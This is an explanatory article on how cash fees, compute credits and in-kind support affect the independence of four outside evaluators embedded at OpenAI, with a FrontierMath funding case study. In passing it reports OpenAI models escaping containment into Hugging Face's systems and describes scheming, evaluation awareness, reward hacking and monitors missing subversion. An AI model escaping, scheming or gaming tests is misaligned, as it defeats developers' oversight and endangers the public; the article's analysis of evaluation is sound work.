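# Payment, credits and evaluator independence in OpenAI's embedded assessment program

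## The program and what independence means

OpenAI's embedded assessment program brings in staff from outside organisations to examine its AI models and the safeguards around them. Unlike ordinary outside testers, they work inside the company and can use some of its internal systems. OpenAI announced the pilot on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, naming four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI calls them "assessors", though most of the field says "evaluators". Reportedly, OpenAI pays Apollo Research and Goodfire in cash, while METR and Transluce take no cash but may accept compute or API credits, which let them use the company's computing power or models without paying.

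An evaluator's access depends on its task. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's list of what evaluators may see, which includes model checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), the code and data behind them, monitoring tools and internal documents. Evaluators may also talk with the staff who did the work. The first assessments cover safeguards and alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended) while a model is still in training or used only inside the company. They accompany OpenAI's "safety cases". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports a definition of a safety case as a structured argument, based on claims that evidence can test, that the company adequately manages the risks of an activity.

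### From a breach to a pilot

In the summer of 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's models had broken out of containment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Public worry about catastrophic risk rose sharply, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and OpenAI's rival Anthropic said it would accept embedded evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records that in September leaders of the most advanced AI companies called for pacing AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step.

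Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Anthropic's offer on 12 September. Independent evaluators would get "employee-like access", which Altman said meant desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found.

The question of who should pay came up within days. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its evaluator, at a price of at least $1 billion over five years. In announcing the choice, Anthropic wrote that such funding should come from pooled or government sources, and that it was paying Accenture itself because neither existed yet.

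OpenAI's next statement, on 22 September, was vaguer than Altman's promise. The company said evaluators might come into its offices for the most sensitive work, but gave no date or terms of access. It named no partner, though it was in talks with groups including METR and Redwood Research, the two organisations that had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Of the two, only METR is in the November pilot. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside safety experts, wrote a companion document that set out four areas for assessment and seven principles for conducting assessments. Under those principles, a developer gets time to fix problems and may request redactions before the evaluator publishes its report.

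A week later, on 29 September, President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord formally named the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies agreed to put "robust internal controls" in place, to work with an "independent external auditor" who would assess whether those controls worked, and to set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports.

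When OpenAI launched its pilot in November, it presented the program as a way of living up to the accord but, Mowshowitz points out, did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. An outside auditor can assess whether controls work by seeing only the records relevant to them, whereas "employee-like access" is a promise about how much of the company the auditor gets to see. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies the accord but clearly falls short of the pledge, though he welcomes OpenAI's decision to take the step voluntarily and with credible partners. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, one of those partners, describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI's answer to NPR was that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects "to deepen these relationships over time".

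The accord now has a hiring deadline. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that on 3 December the White House published commitments under which each of the six companies will hire an external auditor by 31 December. The pledges remain voluntary, and the companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish. OpenAI may well count the four evaluators towards the 31 December deadline, given how it described the pilot in November.

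### The four evaluators

Apollo Research, founded in 2023, specialises in scheming, in which an AI model covertly works against its developers while appearing to cooperate. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to check four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that models do not attempt it under hard testing, that they have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans two public reports. It has worked with OpenAI before, on stress tests of the company's anti-scheming training.

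Goodfire is an interpretability company, which means it studies what goes on inside neural networks. Its researchers will use Goodfire's own software platform to monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs. OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of their findings, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own and how dangerous that might be. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training in which a model is rewarded for successful actions), including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to give. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a separate test of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

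Transluce, also a nonprofit, will run a six-week pilot starting in early December. Its staff will review the tests OpenAI uses after the main training stage to catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but still have details to settle.

Goodfire's work helping engineers debug a training run can be useful to them whether or not outsiders regard Goodfire as independent. Apollo, METR and Transluce, by contrast, will each tell the public something about whether OpenAI's models or tests are as good as the company believes, and the value of their findings depends on the public trusting them. Goodfire's independence would also matter if OpenAI or its customers cited the debugging as outside scrutiny.

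### Why outside evaluation exists

A company that tests the safety of its own models has reasons to be lenient. A bad result can delay a product or give a regulator an argument against the company, and a rival may release its own model in the meantime. This commercial pressure can bias even honest testers, because it affects each of the hundreds of small decisions in safety testing, such as whether an odd transcript counts as a failure or whether another week of searching is worth the delay. The engineers who built a safeguard also tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they built it, so they can miss others. OpenAI accepts at least this second point. Ahmad's document says access should let outsiders "challenge our assumptions, identify risks we may have missed".

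Outside testing at OpenAI predates the pilot. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent evaluations of early model checkpoints since GPT-4, and before GPT-5 it coordinated outside work on risks including deception, long periods of autonomous activity and offensive hacking. Across the industry, though, most outside testing has been done through external interfaces shortly before release. The evaluator sends the model questions or tasks, much as a customer would, and studies its responses.

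Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes gaps in that method. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before its public release. For example, a misaligned model could tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs, which nobody can learn by questioning the model. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would otherwise (evaluation awareness). Apollo argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in concluding that such evaluators are necessary, but its argument about procedures holds up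 regardless.

Researchers outside the pilot have reached a similar view. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents allows deeper and more flexible assessment, under tighter security than remote access would permit. They recommend continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and a clear procedure for escalating concerns. Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months are much shorter than the continuous assessment they recommend, which is reasonable for a first attempt but limits what the pilot can establish.

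An embedded evaluator can see more than an outside one, but it also depends more on the company it is examining. It needs a badge, a machine on the company's network and somebody's approval to open a file, whereas anyone with an ordinary account can test a public model without asking its developer for special access.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

An evaluator is independent in fact when its ties to the company do not affect its judgement, and independent in appearance when an informed outsider would have no good reason to suspect that they do. Both ideas come from financial auditing, and AI evaluators have borrowed freely from auditing. Apollo, for example, says that many of its principles for embedded work build on auditing practice in other high-stakes industries.

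Independence in fact is very hard to observe. It consists of choices like which records to read first, when to stop looking, and whether to write "rarely" or "sometimes" in the summary. A biased choice can look exactly like a sound one, and evaluators may not notice their own bias. Outsiders therefore have to rely on what they can see, such as who pays, who can end the arrangement, and who reads the draft before it is released. Independence in appearance matters more than its name suggests, because it is usually the only kind that outside readers of an evaluator's report can check.

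An evaluator's actual independence can differ from how independent it appears. An evaluator paid a large fee may report exactly what it found, and readers may still discount the result. Another may have no visible tie to the company, but its lead researcher may privately hope for a job there and soften the conclusions.

The word "informed" also matters. An outsider who doesn't know about a tie has no reason to worry about it, so secrecy can create false comfort. Apollo secured OpenAI's agreement to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will document its own conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions. Disclosure leaves the ties in place, but it helps readers decide how far to rely on a report, and it makes interference riskier for a company because the evaluator can tell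 the public about it.

### Three routes of influence

Most people think of a company influencing an evaluator through money or goods. These include fees, computing credits, a lent laptop or a desk, because the evaluator would miss any of them if the company took it away. The company can influence the evaluator without making a threat if the evaluator's managers know, while writing up this year's findings, that the company will decide on next year's contract.

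Access works differently because the company chooses which models, records and employees an evaluator can reach, and that choice shapes the findings before anyone has formed a judgement. An evaluator that sees only one training run cannot report on the others, however honest it is. An evaluator can also lose access, and for a research group whose standing rests on seeing what others cannot, a place inside a leading AI company may be worth more than the fee. Transluce can request more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides each request.

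Control of publication begins to matter when the work is finished and OpenAI can ask for redactions. A company with that power may keep part of the evaluator's judgement from the public without changing the judgement itself. The prospect of redaction can also affect the evaluation, since a team that expects a passage to be removed may not spend two weeks gathering the evidence for it.

An evaluator can be independent by some of these routes but not others. In a hypothetical case, a charity pays an evaluator's whole budget, and the evaluator takes no money, equipment or other support from the AI company it examines. The company gives the evaluator all the access it asks for, including every log of its monitoring system. The evaluator finds that the monitor misses one attack in five, but the company uses a contract clause to remove that figure from the report as confidential. The public reads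 that the monitor "catches most attacks" and doesn't learn how many it misses.

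## Cash payment to Apollo Research and Goodfire

*OpenAI will embed Apollo researchers to investigate AI subversion*, a TechCrunch article published the day the pilot launched, reports that OpenAI pays two of its four evaluators in cash. The headings in OpenAI's own announcement cover scoping, dispute resolution, conflict disclosures, cool-off periods and publication, but not compensation.

Nobody has reported how much OpenAI is paying either firm, when the payments are due, or what share of each firm's income they make up. The share of income probably matters most, since losing $500,000 would be much harder for a firm that earns $2 million a year than for one that earns $50 million. The schedule also matters, because if the last instalment is due after the evaluator submits its report, OpenAI still holds part of the fee while the evaluator is writing.

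The cost of staffing the pilot gives a rough guess at Apollo's fee. Six people for four months is 24 person-months of work. If each person costs Apollo $30,000 a month in salary and overheads (an assumption, and perhaps a low one for this labour market), staffing the pilot costs about $720,000. The pilot is almost certainly a far smaller deal than Anthropic's reported one with Accenture, which works out at $200 million a year or more, though Apollo is also a far smaller firm than Accenture.

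### OpenAI's 2025 terms for outside testers

OpenAI published its general policy on paying outside testers a year before the pilot, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). According to the document, OpenAI offers compensation to all of its third-party assessors, though some decline because of their own views on taking such money. It may pay them directly, subsidise their use of its models "through API credits or otherwise", or both. OpenAI says it offers compensation because the field needs to be well funded and sustainable. It also says that no payment depends on an assessment's results.

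That last rule excludes contingent payment, the most direct way to buy a finding. An evaluator might otherwise get a bonus for concluding that a model is safe, or lose part of its fee for concluding the opposite. A flat fee removes that incentive within a single contract, but a company could follow the rule and still never rehire an evaluator whose report it disliked.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI attached to its policy require testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. If OpenAI paid the final instalment only on publication, the payment would depend on that approval, and so perhaps indirectly on the report's conclusions. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, but outsiders can't rule it out without seeing a payment schedule.

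It is unknown whether the 2025 terms govern the 2026 program. The reported split, with cash for two evaluators and computing support for the others, fits those terms well. OpenAI also worded the ban on contingent payment as a general rule, so it would violate its published commitment if it made Apollo's payment depend on the results. However, the excerpts come from agreements for testing models before release, where outsiders did not work inside the company for months.

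The new agreements allow more openness than the old excerpts did, and at least one clause seems to have changed. The excerpts require testers to keep "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" confidential, so a tester bound by that clause could not publicly disclose what it was paid without permission. Transluce has published the terms of its 2026 pilot, including a paragraph on compensation. Apollo has secured the right to describe the conditions of its work, although it isn't clear whether that includes naming its fee.

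### Apollo's business

Apollo was initially funded by charitable money. It worked under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that lends a young project its legal status and handles its funds, and in 2023 it estimated that it was $1.4 million short for its first year. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant from the foundation's program on risks from advanced AI. Even then, Apollo planned to act as an external auditor of the leading AI companies.

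Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests against a public purpose set out in its charter. It cited fast-growing market demand for its safety research and evaluations. Apollo said it was adopting new governance mechanisms to keep to its mission, and that a separate team would build commercial safety products, starting with tools for monitoring AI agents.

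The first of these products, Watcher, monitors coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with little supervision). Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, a profile of Apollo's chief executive, compares Watcher's approach to the software IT departments use to manage employees' phones. Watcher treats each agent as an untrusted device, applies the customer's rules across the whole organisation and shows the customer's security team what every agent is doing.

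OpenAI sells a coding agent, Codex, that Watcher's customers may want to guard against, so Apollo has a commercial interest in the results of its evaluation of OpenAI. A report that OpenAI's monitors miss subversive behaviour would be good advertising for Watcher. But Apollo may also want OpenAI's goodwill, for instance to keep Watcher working smoothly with Codex. Putting the product staff on a separate team helps, since the people writing the evaluation need not have sales targets, but both teams answer to the same chief executive.

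*The case for AGI safety products* defends this kind of business. It favours products that can make a profit and that also make the most advanced AI systems safer as they improve for customers, and it names evaluation tools and agent monitoring as promising fields. If that is right, Apollo's commercial work need not distract it from its mission. A separate problem arises when a public report is about a possible customer or business partner, because helping that company and informing the public can require different things.

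Apollo has also helped OpenAI build and repair safeguards. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the two organisations jointly developed tests for scheming, found behaviour consistent with it in several companies' models, and stress-tested an early method for reducing it. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* reports that Apollo red-teamed Codex's automatic review feature in September 2026, deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses, and is now helping OpenAI fix what it found.

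Auditors would call this a self-review threat, which arises when someone judges work they helped to produce. One of the four claims in Apollo's current pilot is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. If the evidence for that claim involves a monitor that Apollo helped to patch, Apollo will be partly assessing its own work. It isn't publicly known whether the two projects overlap, but a sentence in the final report could clarify this.

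### Goodfire as evaluator and as consultant

Evaluators tell people outside the team that built a system whether it is as good as the team believes, while consultants help the team improve it. One firm can do both, but the two kinds of work need different protections. Section headings and job titles are not enough to determine whether Goodfire is evaluating OpenAI.

OpenAI, in a description quoted by Mowshowitz, says the main objective of Goodfire's assessment is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", and that the findings are mainly for its own researchers. Unlike Apollo, which has four stated claims to confirm or refute, Goodfire has none. The promise to publish "learnings and findings" along the way offers the public some information, but a research paper about an interesting failure is not a verdict on whether OpenAI's training is safe.

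Goodfire's work is therefore mostly consultancy, with some published research. Yet the summary of OpenAI's announcement lists Goodfire alongside the other three as organisations that will "independently evaluate" alignment, safeguards and monitoring, a label that Goodfire's job description does not fully support.

Payment is normal in consultancy, and here it probably does little to bias the findings that OpenAI receives privately, because engineers gain nothing from a diagnosis that understates the faults in a training run.

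Goodfire has a commercial interest in its published findings, because its researchers will be using the company's own platform. A report that the platform caught a dangerous flaw in one of the world's largest training runs would be a scientific result and also excellent advertising. Neither Goodfire nor OpenAI would have a commercial reason to publicize a flaw that the platform missed. OpenAI could also become a long-term customer for the software, which would make the pilot something like a product trial.

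Goodfire's largest financial stake in OpenAI may come from acquisition talks rather than the fee. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the talks were about "a possible acquisition or partnership" and that Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Mowshowitz reports that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable without a deal.

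Goodfire's refusal to sell to OpenAI counts in its favour, because a firm that wanted OpenAI's money above all else could have taken billions of dollars. But OpenAI could make another offer, and a successful pilot there could raise the price that it or any other buyer would pay. The pilot fee is trivial next to a possible $5 billion sale, so a flat fee offers little reassurance here.

Goodfire is also backed by Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. A reader could suspect Goodfire of going easy on OpenAI as a potential buyer, or of being unusually keen to find fault with an investor's competitor. There is no sign of either. Goodfire should disclose both ties in anything it publishes about OpenAI, because they matter more than the fee.

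### Does payment bias the findings?

The usual worry about paid evaluators can be written as a short argument:

1. OpenAI chooses the evaluator and pays it.
2. The evaluator wants further work from OpenAI.
3. The evaluator's findings depend on judgement.
4. So the evaluator's judgement drifts towards what OpenAI would like to hear.

Nobody has to lie for this to happen, since a slight lean towards the client across many small choices would be enough.

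One argument for company payment is that evaluators need money to hire qualified staff. Apollo needs people who understand how the largest models are trained, and AI companies compete to hire the same people. An evaluator that refuses company money must find funding elsewhere or do without those staff. An independent evaluation can still miss problems if the evaluators don't understand the system.

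Charitable money isn't necessarily independent of the AI industry either. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, an early backer of Apollo). Stan links the next wave of this funding, estimated at $40 billion a year, to two stock-market listings of AI companies. Donors whose wealth depends on those companies' share prices are less directly involved in an evaluation than OpenAI's managers, and nobody has shown that they interfere. But an evaluator that declines payment from OpenAI can still be financially connected to the industry through such donors.

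This is a good defence of paying evaluators, but a much weaker defence of letting the company choose the evaluator it pays. In principle, evaluators could be paid without the company choosing them, as Anthropic conceded when it called for pooled or government funding.

A fixed fee doesn't stop the hope of further work from influencing an evaluator, for the reason given earlier, but concern for its reputation might. Apollo has tested models for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others, and its results appear in the safety documents for OpenAI's models from o1 to GPT-5.5 and for several of Anthropic's Claude Opus models, according to Foresight Institute. If Apollo approved a model that later did serious damage, all of these clients would trust it less. So would the security teams that might buy Watcher, who want a supplier known for finding trouble. Apollo would lose more from this than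 it would gain by pleasing one client.

Reputation protects readers only if somebody eventually discovers an evaluator's mistake and can tell carelessness or favouritism from bad luck. That is difficult in Apollo's field, because a team may honestly miss subversion that the model under test might be trying to hide. If the subversion never causes a visible incident, nobody learns that the report was wrong. Having several testing clients makes it easier for Apollo to withstand losing one, but the clients have similar interests, and all of them would probably be more comfortable with an evaluator that isn't too harsh.

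The argument about judgement is harder to rebut, because whether a model "attempted subversion" depends on what counts as an attempt, and people can disagree about that after reading the same log. An evaluator can limit how far its judgement drifts by fixing its definitions and thresholds before it sees the data, and by showing how it reached its conclusions. Apollo has promised some of this. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, it says both of its reports will describe their methods and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess. Readers will then be able to see where Apollo made a judgement, but they often won't be able to redo it themselves without the underlying records.

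Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. OpenAI must also favour lenient evaluators when it awards the next contract, or evaluators must at least believe that it does. This will sometimes be false. After an embarrassing breach, a company has good reason to rehire whoever is best at finding security flaws, and a report that never criticises anything is of little use as proof of safety. But OpenAI has a stronger interest in accurate findings when it can act on them in private than when customers, regulators and rivals will read them.

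There is already one public example of Apollo criticising a paying client. On 4 December, while the pilot was still under way, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had said earlier that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

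A firm concerned only with keeping its client would have kept quiet, so the episode is evidence against a strong version of the argument. It is weaker evidence about the findings, because complaining about access is comparatively safe for an evaluator. The complaint protects the evaluator's reputation if the results are thin and supports its case for a larger role next time. A conclusion that OpenAI's training rewards subversion would harm OpenAI much more. Apollo's first report will be a better test, especially if the evidence is ambiguous.

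The argument also gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The best evidence on size comes from experiments that vary who pays an inspector, most of which were done outside AI.

### The FrontierMath case

OpenAI's money has already caused trouble for one respected research group, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. In November 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days. Epoch kept most of the problems secret so that AI companies could not train on the answers. The leading models at the time solved under 2% of the benchmark's problems.

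On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the benchmark's problems. Around the same time, Epoch updated its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support, which earlier versions had not mentioned. Few people noticed until January 2025, when a post on the forum LessWrong pointed out that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was funding them. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six contributors had not known about OpenAI's special access to the benchmark, and that most of them weren't sure they would have taken part if they had.

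Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and that it could see the questions and solutions for all but a holdout set of about 50. So OpenAI had announced a striking score on a test that it had paid for and could largely read in advance. It had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied on LessWrong that Epoch had made a mistake in not being more transparent. The contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funding and the data access until around the launch of o3, and Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. Epoch had told some of them that an AI company was paying, but it had not done so systematically and had not named the company. It promised to give future contributors clearer information at the outset about funding, access and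 intended use. It also relied on the holdout set to check OpenAI's scores on problems the company had not seen.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems or that Epoch made them easier for its funder. The best evidence about Epoch's conduct suggests that it did not favor OpenAI. When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch tested it and published a score of about 10%, even though this was far below the December figure and awkward for OpenAI. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a different version of the model or a different set of problems in December, so the gap did not prove that the earlier score was false.

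Epoch seems to have been independent but to have lost much of its appearance of independence, and the secrecy did more of the damage than the money. If the first version of the paper had disclosed that OpenAI funded the test and had access to part of it, mathematicians could have decided whether to contribute with that in mind, and readers could have discounted the o3 score as they saw fit. Instead, both groups had to make these judgments afterward, and some people then wondered what else they had not been told.

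The comparison with Apollo is imperfect because Epoch was building a test that any company's model could take, whereas Apollo is examining OpenAI itself, which leaves more room for judgement and puts more at stake for the client. But the contract terms are comparable. The excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, ten months after the FrontierMath dispute, still treated the terms of an agreement as confidential. Apollo is in a better position than Epoch was, since the public knew about the reported payment from the first day and Apollo can describe the limits on its work. The amount is still undisclosed, as is any figure that would show how much Apollo depends on it.

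## Unpaid work and compute credits at METR and Transluce

METR and Transluce do not charge OpenAI for their work, but both receive things from the company that would otherwise cost money. According to the press account, they take no cash but may accept compute or API credits. That account is correct about the cash but rather imprecise about the rest.

### What the two organisations say they accept

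Transluce published its terms on 13 November, three days before OpenAI announced the program. Transluce says that it and its staff are "not accepting payment from OpenAI for this pilot". OpenAI is paying for the computing power, supplying devices and infrastructure on site, and providing workspace for the embedded team. This support is definite, but paying for one pilot's compute is a narrower benefit than giving credits, which the recipient can often spend on something else.

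The words "for this pilot" should be read literally, because Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* lets it accept funding from AI developers, including in exchange for evaluations or products. If Transluce takes a fee for an evaluation, it must disclose that it was paid and require the developer to do the same. It last updated the policy ten days before publishing the pilot's terms, and as of that update it had carried out no paid evaluations. The policy also allows compute credits that lower the cost of an evaluation "or of related research", as long as Transluce discloses them in the work that used them. Its published terms leave open whether the fuller assessment it intends to do at OpenAI in early 2027 will also be unpaid.

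METR does not appear to have published compensation terms for its part of the program, but its website describes its general policy. METR says there that it "has not accepted funding from AI companies" but uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the fragments of text AI companies use to meter their models, so free tokens amount to API credits. METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided them. OpenAI's description of the current assignment, as Mowshowitz quotes it, mentions "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" without listing the resources.

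The inclusion of "engineering" is surprising because those tokens presumably run the coding agents that help METR build its own software, an ordinary running cost for a technical organisation, whereas tokens used in an evaluation are part of examining the company. The arrangement isn't new. In an earlier appeal to potential donors in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder said that several AI companies gave METR continuing free access for research even when it was not evaluating anything for them. The founder listed this among the reasons METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

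The phrase "may accept credits" understates METR's use of credits, which already covers most of its work. The phrase is also too vague for Transluce, which has described a more limited arrangement.

The difference between paid and unpaid evaluators is also smaller than it sounds. METR and Transluce receive no fee, unlike Apollo, but all three get computing power. OpenAI has promised Apollo "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing" on top of its reported cash payment. Anyone who tests OpenAI's unreleased models has to use machines that OpenAI controls, whoever pays their wages.

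### Four kinds of in-kind support

In-kind support is anything of value other than cash. It gives a company the most influence over an evaluator when it leaves the evaluator better off after the work ends and nobody else could supply it.

METR's search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run may use a great deal of compute, but this is not a gift to METR, because the assessment uses up the compute and METR keeps only its findings. The greater danger is that OpenAI supplies too little, since a team with a small allowance has to stop searching early.

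Only OpenAI can run its unreleased models, but someone else could pay for tests of the released ones. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a precedent, a $600,000 contribution from Coefficient Giving in July 2026 for Epoch's compute budget. Such funding wouldn't remove every link to the industry, given Stan's reporting on how far the foundation's future giving depends on AI companies' share prices.

Credits for the evaluator's other work do leave it better off. If METR uses free tokens to write a paper or build software, it keeps them after the assessment ends. It can also replace the tokens by buying access to a public model, as anyone can. For a task like writing code, METR could switch to another company's model, since it has tokens from five companies. It has less flexibility when it studies how OpenAI's own models behave, because that research needs those models.

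Having five suppliers makes METR less dependent on OpenAI but leaves it dependent on the industry as a whole. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence as excluding equity in the company under evaluation and financial or operational dependence on it. Operational dependence would develop gradually through free tokens for engineering, because an organisation can get used to cheap AI labour and plan its staffing around it.

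METR hasn't published how many free tokens it receives, but a theft gives a rough idea of how many it uses. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public models. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that they used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, and that METR missed it because its own experiments regularly consume large volumes of tokens. If METR's normal use were even half of that $200,000 a week, it would come to about $5 million a year. This is a crude guess, since lax billing alerts could also explain the delay, and METR may pay for some of its tokens. But it suggests that the free tokens could be worth millions of dollars, which is a lot for a nonprofit funded by donations.

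Transluce's staff will return OpenAI's devices and leave its workspace after six weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, similarly supplied METR's embedded team with equipment and workspace. Outsiders could not easily provide these instead, because a company guarding its most valuable models won't want outside laptops on its network. But the equipment and workspace are worth little, and it is hard to imagine anyone softening a finding to keep them.

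The desk may influence evaluators more through the people sitting near it, and paying rent would not change that. Evaluators who share a kitchen with the engineers they are examining will get to like some of them. METR's staff had social ties to AI company employees before any embedding. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to these employees and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges adds that the accounting profession would generally consider an auditor conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people under audit.

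**Staff time.** OpenAI's researchers will spend hours explaining their systems to the evaluators, who couldn't get these explanations from anyone else and will keep what they learn when they leave. METR's founder argued that METR has to keep up with the newest safety research because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models. A team that learns those details at OpenAI will probably do better work at the next company too, within the limits of confidentiality. This knowledge is the most valuable thing an embedded evaluator gets, and it won't appear in any financial accounts.

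The evaluators also give OpenAI staff time. If Transluce sent four people for six weeks, at a cost of $30,000 per person per month (these figures are assumptions), it would be giving OpenAI $180,000 of specialist labour, and its donors would be paying for it.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator with a cash budget of $10 million a year receives $1 million of credits from the company it is examining. These figures are all invented. The credits are valued at list price, which is what an ordinary customer would pay, and supplying them costs the company 20% of that. On paper, the credits add 10% to the evaluator's resources, but how much they help depends on what it would have bought without them.

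| How the evaluator uses the credits | Cash the evaluator saves | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| All on an assessment it could not have run otherwise | $0 | $200,000 |
| Half on that assessment, half on research it had planned to pay for | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| All on research it had planned to pay for | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |

When all the credits go into the assessment, the evaluator still has $10 million for its own priorities. It has run a bigger assessment, which may help its reputation, but the evaluator wouldn't have to cancel any other project if the company withdrew the credits. The credits save it nothing only because it had not budgeted for this compute. If it had set aside $300,000 for it, the credits would save that $300,000, and the other $700,000 would buy extra testing.

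If the evaluator can use half of the credits for other research, it frees up $500,000 in cash, enough to pay one researcher for about 16 months at $30,000 a month. The benefit is smaller if the evaluator would have spent less than that on computing power. If it had planned to spend only $100,000, for example, it saves that amount and gets another $400,000 of experiments that it didn't think were worth the list price. That half of the credits is then worth between $100,000 and $500,000 to the evaluator.

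The company's cost is the same in every row. In the middle row, the $500,000 of research credits costs the company only $100,000 to supply, so each dollar it spends is worth up to five dollars to the evaluator, compared with one dollar for a cash grant. Credits are therefore a cheap way for an AI company to be generous, but if it withdrew them, the evaluator would lose up to five times what the company saved. The ratio shrinks when computing power is scarce, because a company with more customers than it can serve gives up a sale for every free token, and its true cost approaches the list price.

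Disclosure rules written for cash can also leave out credits. Transluce promises to publish the share of its revenue that comes from AI developers and their employees, but it defines "funding" as monetary donations or revenue and covers compute credits in a separate clause. Under such a policy, the evaluator in the example could probably accept its $1 million of credits and report that 0% of its revenue came from AI companies, unless it counted donated goods as revenue, as some nonprofits do. Transluce must still mention credits in any research that uses them, but its policy doesn't require it to state their value.

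Stating the value is not difficult. MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, lists access to ChatGPT Pro and Codex from OpenAI on its *Financial Transparency* page as a non-cash donation worth an estimated $120,000. METR could publish a similar figure for each company, ideally split between evaluations and everything else. Readers could then see whether "significant" means 2% or 40% of METR's budget.

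### Who pays them instead

Donations provide most of METR's funding. Its first large institutional grant came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and its published list of supporters includes American foundations such as Pew and Packard and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. METR also receives public money through support from the British government's AI Security Institute and a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office, which provides a small part of its income.

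METR's *Why donate?* states that METR cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. In the earlier appeal, however, METR's founder said it was open to gifts from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding.

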